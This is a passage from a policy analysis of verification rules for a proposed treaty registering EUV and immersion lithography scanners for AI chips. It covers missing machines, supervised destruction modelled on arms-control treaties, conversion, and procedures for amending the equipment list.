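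UNMOVIC also wrote to Iraq's neighbours to ask whether any of the equipment had passed through. Iran replied in March 2005 that it had found no such scrap in its yards, and Saudi Arabia had not answered by the end of May. Inspectors tracing a missing scanner would need a deadline for such answers and a right to visit, because a written denial is weak evidence.

A looted scanner would probably be ruined, because looters would not protect the optics. Inspectors would still want the remains, so each key module should have a permanent number that a scrap dealer could read after someone has cut the machine apart.

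### Iran's uncounted centrifuge parts

In Iran, inspectors lost track of centrifuge parts without any looting. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of its centrifuge rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin to enrich uranium, and of the bellows that join sections of tube in some models. Inspectors could count and number these parts, and cameras monitored the workshops that made them. This system was similar to a registry of key modules with monitoring at the factory.

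The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the extra access that the deal had provided. The cameras continued to record, but Iran kept the recordings and promised to hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June an attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a workshop at Karaj and destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there. Iran removed the other three. When it later showed inspectors the remains, the destroyed camera's storage unit was missing. The IAEA could not install replacements until December. In June 2022 Iran took down 27 of the agency's cameras across the country, and the IAEA eventually reported that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotor tubes and bellows.

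"Continuity of knowledge" means an unbroken chain of evidence from one count to the next. Without it, inspectors could not tell whether any rotor tubes were missing, because they no longer knew how many there should be. Suppose Iran declared 10,000 tubes and inspectors counted 10,000. The figures would match even if Iran had made another 2,000 during the gap and stored them elsewhere.

After a gap in monitoring like this, inspectors could account for existing scanners much more easily than for rotor tubes. Each scanner has a number and a history, so inspectors who returned after two years could look for the same machines. The bigger problem would be at factories, which could build new scanners unrecorded. A maker building 20 scanners a year, as Shanghai Aishengna plans to in 2027, could finish ten in the six months or so that Karaj had no working IAEA cameras. Inspectors could try to estimate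 how many were built from purchases of lenses and light sources, but this works poorly once all the suppliers are in the same country.

The treaty body could also avoid one weakness of the Iranian arrangement, in which Iran held the only recordings and access to them became something to bargain over. Cameras at scanner factories should send encrypted copies of their footage abroad every day. If the state objects to foreigners seeing its production line, it could hold part of the key, so that nobody could view the footage without its consent. The copies abroad would still keep the footage from being lost, and the treaty body would know within hours if a day's copy was missing.

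### Who has to prove what

The state that declared a machine should have to account for it, because that state has the owner's records, can question the staff, and agreed to its registry entry. It could do so by producing the machine or identifiable remains, or by documenting a transfer that the receiving state confirms.

A state accused of having someone else's machine can't prove that the scanner is nowhere on its territory. ASML had the same difficulty in 2026, when the senior administration officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg declined to provide documents, saying that the information was sensitive. It may have been, but withholding it left the company with nothing specific to disprove. Under a treaty, an accuser should have to give inspectors something they can check, such as a place, a serial number or a shipping date. The treaty body could keep this confidential and announce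 only whether it justified a visit. It should also record accusations that are never confirmed, since a government could use repeated visits to study a rival's fabs.

Iraq's experience shows why a missing machine should not be presumed diverted. Before the 2003 war, Iraq had to account for its old weapons. It had destroyed many of them in 1991 without inspectors present and could not fully document this. Some governments treated the gaps as evidence of hidden stocks. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence of such stocks, although it did not rule out small quantities. A scanner treaty should therefore call a machine "missing" when nobody has accounted for it, and "diverted" only when there is positive evidence that someone took it for forbidden use.

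The safest planning assumption is that a missing machine works and is still in the country of its last declared holder. On the earlier assumptions about speed and yield, one immersion scanner could print the critical layers of about 750,000 working AI processors a year. Inspectors would add this number to their upper estimate of what that country could produce. Until the country resolved the case, it could also lose the right to buy scanners of that class and have to accept more frequent visits.

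These consequences should be much lighter if the owner reported the loss within days. Otherwise, a manager who discovered a theft would have a strong reason to leave the record unchanged and hope that inspectors picked another machine. States also need time, perhaps a year, to correct honest mistakes in the first inventory, with no penalty for anything they disclose themselves.

The Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007 without establishing where most of the missing equipment had gone. The investigation into a missing scanner can end after 120 days, but the scanner should stay on the missing list until somebody finds it or proves that it no longer exists, because it could work for 30 years. The treaty body would review each case every year. It could relax the buying restrictions after, say, five years if the state had cooperated and nothing suggested that the scanner was running. But the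 scanner would still count towards the state's total, and any module from it that reached a repair centre would reopen the case.

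## Proving that a scanner has been destroyed

Inspectors will look for a scanner that goes missing, but not for one that its owner has reported as scrapped. A false report of scrapping is one of the safest ways to hide a working machine from the registry. Suppose a state reports scrapping 20 immersion scanners a year but secretly keeps two of them. After seven years it would have 14 scanners recorded as scrapped, one more than the 13 that could print all the wafers for Huawei's 2026 target.

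### What the AI proposals require

Baker includes this trick in his list of ways to cheat, and his wording covers both chips and the machines that make them. He would counter it with "elimination inspections", in which inspectors watch a specified procedure and cameras record it when no inspector is present. He doesn't describe the procedure for a machine.

He also suggests an alternative for chips: making owners store them until they are unusable or obsolete. This works much less well for scanners, which can run for 30 years. On the earlier assumptions, inspectors would have to check a stored immersion scanner three times a year to leave no time for undetected printing. At a quarter of a day per check, eight years of checks would take six staff-days, not counting travel. Two inspectors could watch the scanner being destroyed in the same six staff-days, and nobody would have to check it again.

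The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets stricter rules, though again only for chips. Owners may not destroy retired chips without oversight, must use an approved method, and need permission to salvage or resell any components. The chips still count as working until the process ends with a destruction certificate. Oversight is needed because outsiders can't tell unsupervised destruction from diversion. Iraq had this problem after it destroyed weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present.

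The draft's rule for fabs that close or change their work doesn't specify what should happen to the scanners inside. With a registry, the treaty body could keep monitoring the building until every scanner had reached another registered site or been destroyed.

### What arms control treaties destroyed

| Treaty | What the owner did | Evidence | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Burned, blew up or launched missiles, and cut up launchers | Inspectors watched, and both sides signed | 2,692 missiles |
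| 1991 START treaty, bombers | Cut off the tail and wings, and cut the fuselage in two | Remains left in view of satellites, or an inspection | Over 4,000 warheads per side, across all weapon types |
| Conventional forces treaty | Cut, crushed, smashed or blew up tanks and other weapons | Inspections at declared sites | Over 69,000 weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, production plants | Destroyed or converted the plant | Inspectors checked each item on an inventory | 97 plants |

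The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) required an inspector to confirm the type and number of items just before destruction began. Crews had to cut launchers "at locations that are not assembly joints", so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that the United States eliminated 846 missile systems and the Soviet Union 1,846. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* dates the end of the work to 1 June 1991, three years after the treaty came into force.

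Under the same protocol, the owner could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance equipment beforehand, so crews destroyed the large parts while the owner kept some of the most sensitive ones. This was acceptable because the treaty banned missiles and launchers, not warheads. The same approach would be a mistake for scanners because their largest parts include the frame and cabinets, which are among the easiest to replace.

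START's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1991) added a useful step for mobile missiles, in which inspectors read each missile's unique identifier before it was destroyed. They therefore knew which missiles were destroyed as well as how many. A bomber's owner had 60 days to cut it up, then had to leave the remains in the open for 90 days unless the other side inspected them sooner. Scher and colleagues note that START's limits as a whole made each side phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

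Satellites can't see a scanner inside a building, and a pile of broken glass outside would prove little. Owners should still keep the remains so that inspectors can examine them later. Inspectors might attend only half of all eliminations, chosen at random, but this would deter cheating only if they could also check the ones they missed. Otherwise, an owner could wait to see whether inspectors came, destroy the real scanner if they did, and fake its destruction if they didn't.

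Even when a treaty requires destruction, the parties can disagree about how much is enough. According to Baker, Russia disputed in 2001 whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile. The parties to a scanner treaty would face the same question about modules.

Under the conventional forces treaty, states could choose among several methods for destroying each weapon. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) let a crew destroy a tank by disabling the gun and squeezing the hull and turret until each was at least 20% narrower. The crew could instead drop a wrecking ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in three places and the turret in one. The tank had to arrive with its hull, turret and main gun, but the owner could keep most other parts. An *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the protocol explains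 that the choice of tool, such as TNT or plastic explosive, doesn't matter if the result meets the standard. The Joint Consultative Group (1995), the treaty's standing committee, later approved another procedure. A scanner treaty should similarly define the result and let owners choose their tools.

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides a weapons plant's equipment into specialised and standard equipment. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines specialised equipment as the main production line, weapon-filling machines and anything else built specially for weapons work, including dedicated spares. Standard equipment is what ordinary chemical companies use. A state has to destroy both kinds if it destroys the plant, but only the specialised kind if it converts the plant to civilian work, according to OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*.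 Fourteen states declared 97 plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

None of this evidence covers undeclared items. The OPCW verified in January 2016 that all of Syria's declared chemical weapons had been destroyed, but this did not settle doubts about whether Syria had declared everything.

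### Which parts have to go

The convention's division doesn't carry over directly, because an immersion scanner has no parts made specially for AI. Only the masks are specific to an AI processor, and a mask shop can make new ones. A scanner treaty should therefore divide the modules by how hard they are to replace, as the table does for an immersion scanner. The table's last column is a suggestion.

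| Module | How hard to replace | At elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Projection optics | Hardest, with very few makers | Destroy |
| Wafer stage | Hard, though there is a second-hand trade | Destroy, or move to a registered scanner |
| Illuminator | Hard, but owners rarely need a new one | Destroy |
| Light source | Two main suppliers, and it wears out | Resell with its record |
| Mask stage | Moderately hard | Resell to a declared repair centre |
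| Frame | A good engineering firm could make one | Cut up, or return to the maker |
| Control electronics | Easiest | Resell after wiping the data |

Destroying only the optics is enough as long as the state can't get new lenses. Suppose a state retires 40 immersion scanners, crushes their lenses and keeps everything else. If its own industry learns to make lenses, it could soon have 40 hidden scanners. Under the counting rule suggested earlier, complete sets of the other key modules, above a maintenance allowance, count as potential machines, so most of the 40 would stay in the registry.

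The state should also destroy a second module, and the wafer stage is the best choice. For illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that the state learns to make good lenses within ten years, and a 30% chance that it learns to make good wafer stages. If it has destroyed only the lenses, there is a 30% chance that it can turn the remaining parts into working scanners. If it has destroyed the stages as well, it needs both skills, and the chance falls to 9% if the two are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be between 9% and 30%. Destroying the illuminator instead of the stage would help less, because a company that can make projection lenses can probably make illuminators.

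The illuminator should still be destroyed. There is little demand for used ones, so the owner loses almost nothing. Wafer stages are worth more, so an owner should be allowed to move one into a registered scanner, or into the state's maintenance stock if there is room.

EUV machines need a stricter rule. The builders of the Shenzhen prototype reportedly used parts from older ASML machines, so even parts of limited use to a fab may help someone trying to copy the technology. The owner should destroy the light source, both stages and all the optics. Only about 350 of these machines are in use, so the lost salvage would be small.

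### A procedure for one scanner

The steps below are for an immersion scanner. They combine the arms control methods with the registry record described earlier, since no published AI proposal sets out a procedure for scanners.

1. **Give notice.** The owner reports the retirement 30 days before disconnecting the machine and lists what will happen to each key module. If the treaty body rejects the plan, the scanner stays sealed and counted until they agree.
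2. **Identify the scanner while it still runs.** Inspectors compare the nameplate and seals with the record. The scanner measures the small optical errors of its own lens, and inspectors compare the pattern with earlier readings, if tests have shown that such patterns are reliable.
3. **Disconnect it.** Engineers cut off the power, drain the gases and cooling water, and separate the modules. Inspectors seal the optics housing before it leaves the frame.
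4. **Match the modules.** Inspectors read the number on each key module. If one doesn't match, they treat the registered module as missing and pause the elimination.
5. **Destroy the listed parts.** Inspectors watch without a break from the moment they check the seal until the parts are in pieces.
6. **Document the remains.** Inspectors weigh and photograph them and take a few samples. The owner keeps the rest in a sealed container for 90 days in case another member raises a question.
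7. **Sign the certificate.** It gives the scanner's registry number, the module numbers, the method, the weights before and after, and the destination of each surviving module. The owner, the national authority and the lead inspector all sign.
8. **Close the record.** The status becomes "eliminated". The treaty body keeps the record permanently and never reuses the number.

The treaty also has to specify when a scanner stops being counted. Under START's protocol, a bomber stopped being counted as soon as the crew had cut off its tail, but a silo counted as holding a missile until the crew had destroyed the silo to a set depth. The silo rule suits scanners better. A scanner would stop being counted only when inspectors had seen its optics destroyed, and its record would stay open until every other key module had a confirmed destination.

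A lens has to be destroyed more thoroughly than a launcher, because half a truck chassis is useless but half a lens still has a polished surface that a competitor could measure. Crushing the lens into pieces no larger than, say, a centimetre would prevent this. A cheater might also swap in a cheaper lens before the crushing. Lenses for 193 nm light are mostly fused silica, which is noticeably less dense than common optical glass, so weighing a fragment in air and then in water would expose a crude fake. This test wouldn't expose a fake made of plain fused silica, which anyone can buy, so continuous observation between steps 2 and 5 is much better evidence than the fragments.

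Inspectors could attend every elimination instead of sampling. If scanners last 30 years, about 78 of the 2,350 EUV and immersion machines would be retired in an average year. At six staff-days each, attending every elimination would take about 470 staff-days, adding 17% to the 2,740 estimated earlier for routine work. Fewer machines should be retired at first, because most are much less than 30 years old.

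The loss of a scanner in a fire or other accident requires the same evidence. The INF Treaty gave the owner 48 hours to report an accidental loss and let the other side inspect the site. The conventional forces treaty asked for documents within 90 days and capped such losses at 1.5% of a state's holdings in each category. For the world's immersion scanners, 1.5% would be 30 machines, so a similar cap would offer no protection. START had a better rule for damaged items, which still had to go through elimination even if the owner judged them beyond repair.

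Museums should get no special allowance for working scanners. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe let each state keep two working examples of each type for display. Each state could also display disabled items, up to 1% of its holdings or eight items, whichever was more. Visitors can't tell whether a scanner still has its lens, so a museum would lose nothing by showing one without it.

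### Disabling a scanner instead

Some owners and governments will want to keep the option of using a scanner again. An owner could lock the scanner's software, or remove the lens and store it in a sealed box under the treaty body's control, preferably in another country.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states could temporarily turn a chemical weapons plant into one for destroying the weapons, but OPCW's rules required that restarting production there take at least as long as at a closed plant. A similar test for scanners would require that a disabled machine take at least as long to restart as a sealed one in storage. A software lock would fail this test because somebody with the key could undo it in minutes. Holding the machine's lens abroad would pass, since the owner would have to get it back, install it and realign the machine.

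A disabled scanner should stay in the registry's count. Disabling is most useful in a treaty's early years, when a government may doubt that the agreement will last and refuse to destroy machines it can't buy again. If that government later left the treaty, it would demand back the lenses that had been removed from its scanners, so the treaty has to specify in advance whether the country holding them must return them.

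### Converting it to permitted work

Conversion has to remove a capability to be useful. Moving an immersion scanner from AI processors to phone processors removes none, because the machine can switch back with a change of masks. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, a state could turn a tank into a bulldozer or a fire engine only after ruining the gun and cutting away part of the armour. The treaty also limited how many tanks each state could convert.

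The equivalent for an immersion scanner is to replace the projection optics with a dry lens and destroy the old ones. Draining the water isn't enough, since the owner could put it back. An immersion lens also doesn't focus properly in air, so a drained machine wouldn't be a good dry scanner. After the conversion, the registry would list the machine as a dry scanner, with the shorter record suggested for that class. Few owners would pay for this if they could buy a used dry scanner instead.

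Conversion makes more sense for whole fabs. A fab could give up its immersion and EUV scanners and keep making car chips on its older machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors unimpeded access to a converted plant for ten years, and a lithography treaty could require the same. Inspectors would mainly need to confirm that no immersion scanner had come back and that the owner had given up spare lenses and other key modules. The convention similarly treats dedicated spares as specialised equipment.

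### Who bears the loss

An owner retiring a worn-out scanner loses little by destroying it. The loss is much larger if a treaty makes states give up working machines. Suppose a used immersion scanner is worth $25 million and its resaleable parts fetch $5 million. Destroying 100 such scanners would cost their owners $2.5 billion, and selling the parts would recover $500 million of that.

Germany had one of the largest obligations under the conventional forces treaty, which cost it an estimated 100 million marks or more. It met a substantial part by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies instead of destroying them. Scanner owners could likewise sell to another registered fab, but this wouldn't reduce the number of scanners in the world. A treaty that aimed to reduce that number would need a fund to compensate owners. The fund should pay only after receiving a signed destruction certificate,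 which would give owners a reason to want inspectors there.

Owners would also offer their worst machines for destruction first. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships to be scrapped. An AI treaty could likewise list scanners by registry number, or give a state less credit for destroying one that no longer works.

Selling harmless parts is worth allowing, even though it recovers only some of the owner's loss. A complete ban on salvage, like the default rule for chips in the draft treaty, would waste parts that repair centres need to keep registered scanners running. START let owners reuse the truck under a missile launcher after cutting off part of its chassis, provided that nobody lengthened it again. Similarly, an owner could sell a light source for use in a registered scanner, but would have to hand it to a declared repair centre if they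 couldn't name a buyer.

### Hazards and secrets

The laser in a DUV scanner contains fluorine, which is toxic and corrosive. An EUV machine uses flammable hydrogen and accumulates tin residue. Technicians should remove these materials after inspectors have identified the running machine and before anyone cuts or crushes it. START likewise let crews remove fuel from missiles before destroying them. Crushing a lens produces fine dust, so it requires an enclosed crusher well away from the fab's cleanroom.

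Inspectors can confirm that a lens has been destroyed without seeing inside it. The crew can put the sealed housing into the crusher whole, so that inspectors see only a numbered box go in and fragments come out. The test of the lens's optical errors could show them only a match or mismatch, with the detailed readings kept under a joint seal in case of a dispute. This protects Zeiss's designs, but inspectors then have to trust the software that makes the comparison. Engineers from the treaty body should check that software beforehand, using lenses they know to be the same or different.

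The maker may prefer to destroy its lenses at its own plant. That would keep outsiders away from the optics and concentrate the work at a few well-equipped sites, as the missile treaties did with their elimination facilities. But a lens could disappear on the way, and the maker has a use for good lenses. For immersion machines, the treaty could let the owner choose where the lens is destroyed, provided the housing travels under seal and inspectors watch it being crushed at the plant. EUV optics are scarce enough that inspectors should travel with them.

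## Changing the list as chipmaking changes

Any list of scanners will go out of date as fabs upgrade old machines and companies invent new ways to print chips. It will miss machines that matter, and it may still require full records for some that have become unimportant. A treaty therefore needs a procedure for changing the list. The most important features of that procedure are how quickly a change takes effect and whether one state can block it.

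### How four existing lists change

| List | Who proposes | Who decides | How long it takes | Can a state opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement, export controls | Any of 42 members | All members, by consensus, once a year | Up to a year, then months for national laws | Yes, each state writes its own rules |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, annexes | Any member | Passes if nobody objects; otherwise the yearly conference decides | About 12 months unopposed, 20 months in 2018–2020 | No |
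| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | Any party | Two-thirds of the parties voting | At least a year | Only by leaving |
| IAEA Additional Protocol, equipment annex | Not specified, but experts advise | The IAEA's 35-member board | Four months after the board decides | No |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia, but not China. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the list, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted the blocked controls themselves. According to an analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024), the other members can't easily expel Russia because it would have to vote for its own removal.

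Members began adopting their own controls in 2024, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. That September, the US Commerce Department introduced a framework that waives some licences for countries with matching controls. The EU's latest update, in September 2026, adds equipment for inspecting EUV masks and machines that clean wafers one at a time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

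Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still reach consensus on less contentious items. In December 2025 they updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can delay a technical change but can't block it. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the executive council has 90 days from the proposal's receipt to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no member state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. If a member state objects, the yearly conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

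The first change to Schedule 1, the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, followed the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks. The council recommended this in January 2019, but Russia objected and proposed its own list. In November the conference adopted the original proposal and a revised version of Russia's. The changes took effect in June 2020, about 600 days after the first proposal. The delay did limited harm, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, even if no schedule lists it.

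The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on substances already on its list by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. The vote must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. In 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of a class of refrigerants by ten years. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties added another class of refrigerants this way in 2016, and the United States did not ratify the change until 2022. Under the same rules, the parties to a scanner treaty could easily tighten the limits for immersion machines but would struggle to add a new kind of machine.

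The equipment annex of the IAEA's Additional Protocol has the fastest amendment procedure on paper. Its drafters took the list from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, in the 1990s. The suppliers have revised their list many times since, including after a three-year review that ended in 2013, but the IAEA's board has never amended the annex. As a result, states license exports of some nuclear equipment that they don't have to report to the agency. The protocol doesn't require the board to review the annex.

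### National lists in December 2026

Export controls on scanners are already diverging. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States differ on which machines, buyers and maintenance work they cover, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). The Netherlands bars EUV exports to China and requires licences for the more advanced immersion machines. Since July 2023, Japan has required licences to export 23 categories of chipmaking equipment to any country. The United States also restricts named companies and fabs, and is generally stricter with its own suppliers.

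The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *MATCH Act* (2026) is an attempt to force these lists to match. It gives American agencies 150 days to certify that allied suppliers have adopted matching controls. If the allies haven't, the United States would claim authority over foreign machines that rely on American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had also replaced a ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. If ASML got permission, its engineers could still help check a registry's entries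 for China.

The Dutch government supports some controls but objects to Washington making them. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the U.S. bill "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). In Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, the trade minister gives the Dutch position that every country is responsible for its own laws. There is also a lot of money involved, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, or around €9 billion on its forecast of €43–45 billion.

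The treaty needs one list for reporting, though states could keep their own export controls. With separate national lists, if the Netherlands listed a machine and the buyer's country didn't, ASML would report the sale but nobody would report the machine's arrival. The registry could not use the Wassenaar list, since China has no say in it and Russia has a veto.

### What the draft AI treaty postpones

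Scher and colleagues define AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. They give lithography as one example and leave a fuller list to an annex. This keeps technical detail out of the main text but postpones deciding whether to include immersion scanners, an issue on which the United States and China have opposite interests. The treaty could come into force while its members still disagree about which sales need approval.

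The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with a rule on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, but supplier states did not publish their first list of that equipment until 1974. A four-year delay would be worse for scanners, because states could stockpile them in the meantime. Negotiators should at least agree on a first list before signing.

Under the draft, the head of the technical body proposes changes to definitions, and either the United States or China can veto them. The draft sets no deadline for a veto. In an emergency, the head can change some limits immediately, for up to 30 days unless the Executive Council approves an extension. This power covers the limits on training runs, the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the list of chipmaking equipment. The draft also calls for a review conference every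 three years.

### Four ways to keep a scanner list current

One way to compare procedures is to ask how many machines a maker could build before the list covered them:

unlisted machines = machines built per year × years until listing

The table uses 20 machines a year, which is what Shanghai Aishengna reportedly plans for 2027. The waits are rough assumptions.

| Method | Longest likely wait | Machines built meanwhile | Main weakness |
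|---|---|---|---|
| Technical committee that can amend the list | 6 months | 10 | States may not trust its members |
| Automatic review every three years | 3 years | 60 | Slow if a machine appears just after a review |
| Threshold tied to a measured capability | None, if the measure fits | 0 | A new method may not fit the measure |
| Temporary listing that lapses unless confirmed | A few days | 0 | One state may be able to block confirmation |

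Once the list covered the machines built during the wait, owners would still have to declare them. But inspectors would have to rely on the maker's count, because they would not have watched those machines leave the factory. A dozen or so machines can be enough to matter, so even a one-year wait could be too long.

A permanent **technical committee** could act fastest. Neutral members would be hard to find, as they are for a national authority. A committee with equal numbers of members from rival countries would be more trusted, but it might deadlock.

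**Review dates** are too slow to rely on alone, but they make somebody look at the list. They might have kept the IAEA's annex up to date. The Montreal Protocol requires expert assessments at least every four years, while the U.S. Senate text of the MATCH Act would require agencies to identify the equipment it covers within 60 days and then every year.

A **measured threshold** covers new models automatically, but its number can become outdated. Between 1996 and 2002, the American government raised its export control limit for civilian computer sales to countries such as China from 7 billion theoretical operations a second to 190 billion, because ordinary computers kept getting faster. A scanner threshold might have to move the other way, to cover less capable machines, if dangerous AI came to need less computing power.

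Temporary listing is best for machines that nobody anticipated. It needs to last long enough for engineers to test the machine, which probably takes more than 30 days. It should also require only reporting, so that a mistaken listing means some paperwork for the maker rather than a sales ban that could ruin a small company.

### A machine that fits the purpose but not the wording

Suppose a company starts selling a machine that applies a film that separates into fine parallel lines when baked. A dry 193 nm scanner first prints coarse guide lines at a pitch of 120 nm. The film then divides that pitch by four, to 30 nm, which is fine enough for the fins of a 7 nm chip.

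The treaty names EUV and immersion scanners, and also covers any other machine that can pattern below 90 nm without multi-patterning. A company that plans to sell 24 coaters a year argues that its coater prints nothing, and that the dry scanner used with it can't get below about 104 nm on its own. Both points are correct, so the treaty covers neither machine.

| Day | Procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention | Temporary listing |
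|---|---|---|
| 0 | A member proposes adding the coater | The treaty body lists the coater |
| 30 | Evaluation continues | Maker and owners declare existing coaters |
| 90 | The council recommends adoption | An independent laboratory is testing one |
| 180 | Approved, if nobody objects | Test results go to all members |
| 360 | The duty to report begins | Members confirm the listing or it lapses |

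Under the first procedure, the company could sell about 24 coaters before anyone had to report one. If its government objected and the case took 600 days, as the Novichok case did, the company could sell about 39. The objection might also lead to a bargain, as Russia's did, that would add both the coater and a rival country's machine to the list.

With temporary listing, the treaty body would know about every declared coater within a month. If tests showed that the film left too many flaws for large processors, members could let the listing lapse. But if confirmation needed consensus, the maker's government could end the listing by objecting, even if tests showed that the film was good enough for large processors.

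The two procedures work better together. The treaty body would list the coater temporarily on the day someone proposed a permanent listing, and the temporary listing would last until members decided on the proposal. To prevent endless renewals, the body could not list the same machine temporarily again without new evidence.

Members would also have to decide what to list. Adding the coater would bring in 24 machines a year, while adding every dry scanner to the upper tier would bring in about 500 at once. A narrower rule would list the coater and require full records for dry scanners only at sites with a coater.

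### Taking machines off the list

Export-control lists drop goods that have become common or lost their military value. A scanner treaty should be more careful about removing old machines, because an immersion scanner can print the same chips in 2036 as in 2026, even if much better machines exist by then. If the treaty limits AI relative to the best systems of the day, the scanner matters less each year. Under a fixed limit, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, it matters as much as before, and more if algorithms improve.

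There are still good reasons to remove a class, though its age alone should not be enough. A trial might show that its chips cost too much to be useful, or the remaining machines might be beyond repair.

Removal is also hard to undo. If 2% of dry 193 nm scanners change hands each year, about 50 of the 500 would have new owners after five years off the list, and finding those scanners would require another inventory. A class should therefore move first from full records to yearly totals, and leave the list only after a further review. The treaty body should keep the old records.

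Under consensus voting, one state can keep an obsolete class on the list if entries stay until members agree to remove them, or force out a class that still matters if entries expire unless members agree to renew them. Permanent entries should stay by default, because keeping unnecessary records does much less harm than losing track of scanners. Temporary entries should expire unless renewed, or states will be reluctant to allow them at all.

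### Keeping the list from becoming a trade weapon

China has reason to suspect that lists of chipmaking equipment are meant to hold back its industry. The committee version of the MATCH Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), opens by describing the advantage America and its allies have in the technology behind advanced computing. *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the bill would also restrict five Chinese chip companies by statute. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing has denounced the American measures as such a threat.

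Companies can also shape a list for commercial reasons. An early version of the bill would have banned sales to China of cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep holes at very low temperatures. Equipment suppliers objected to the bill's broader restrictions, and a House committee dropped the ban on these tools. The change may have been justified, but a treaty body should have to publish its technical reasons for removing an item.

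The draft treaty would make these suspicions worse, because the United States and China could each veto sales of any machine added to the list. Each government would therefore have a reason to veto any listing that affected its own toolmakers, even one the treaty needed.

The treaty could reduce this problem by separating decisions about reporting from decisions about sales restrictions. A two-thirds vote could add a machine to the reporting list, while Washington and Beijing could keep their vetoes over restrictions on sales. Proposals would describe a capability instead of naming a company, and would have to cover any of the proposer's own machines that met the description. Even so, both governments might refuse to be outvoted on reporting, since a new maker's first records would show competitors how many machines it had built and who had bought them. For the first two years after a listing,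 the treaty body could keep those records to itself and give other states only a total for all makers.
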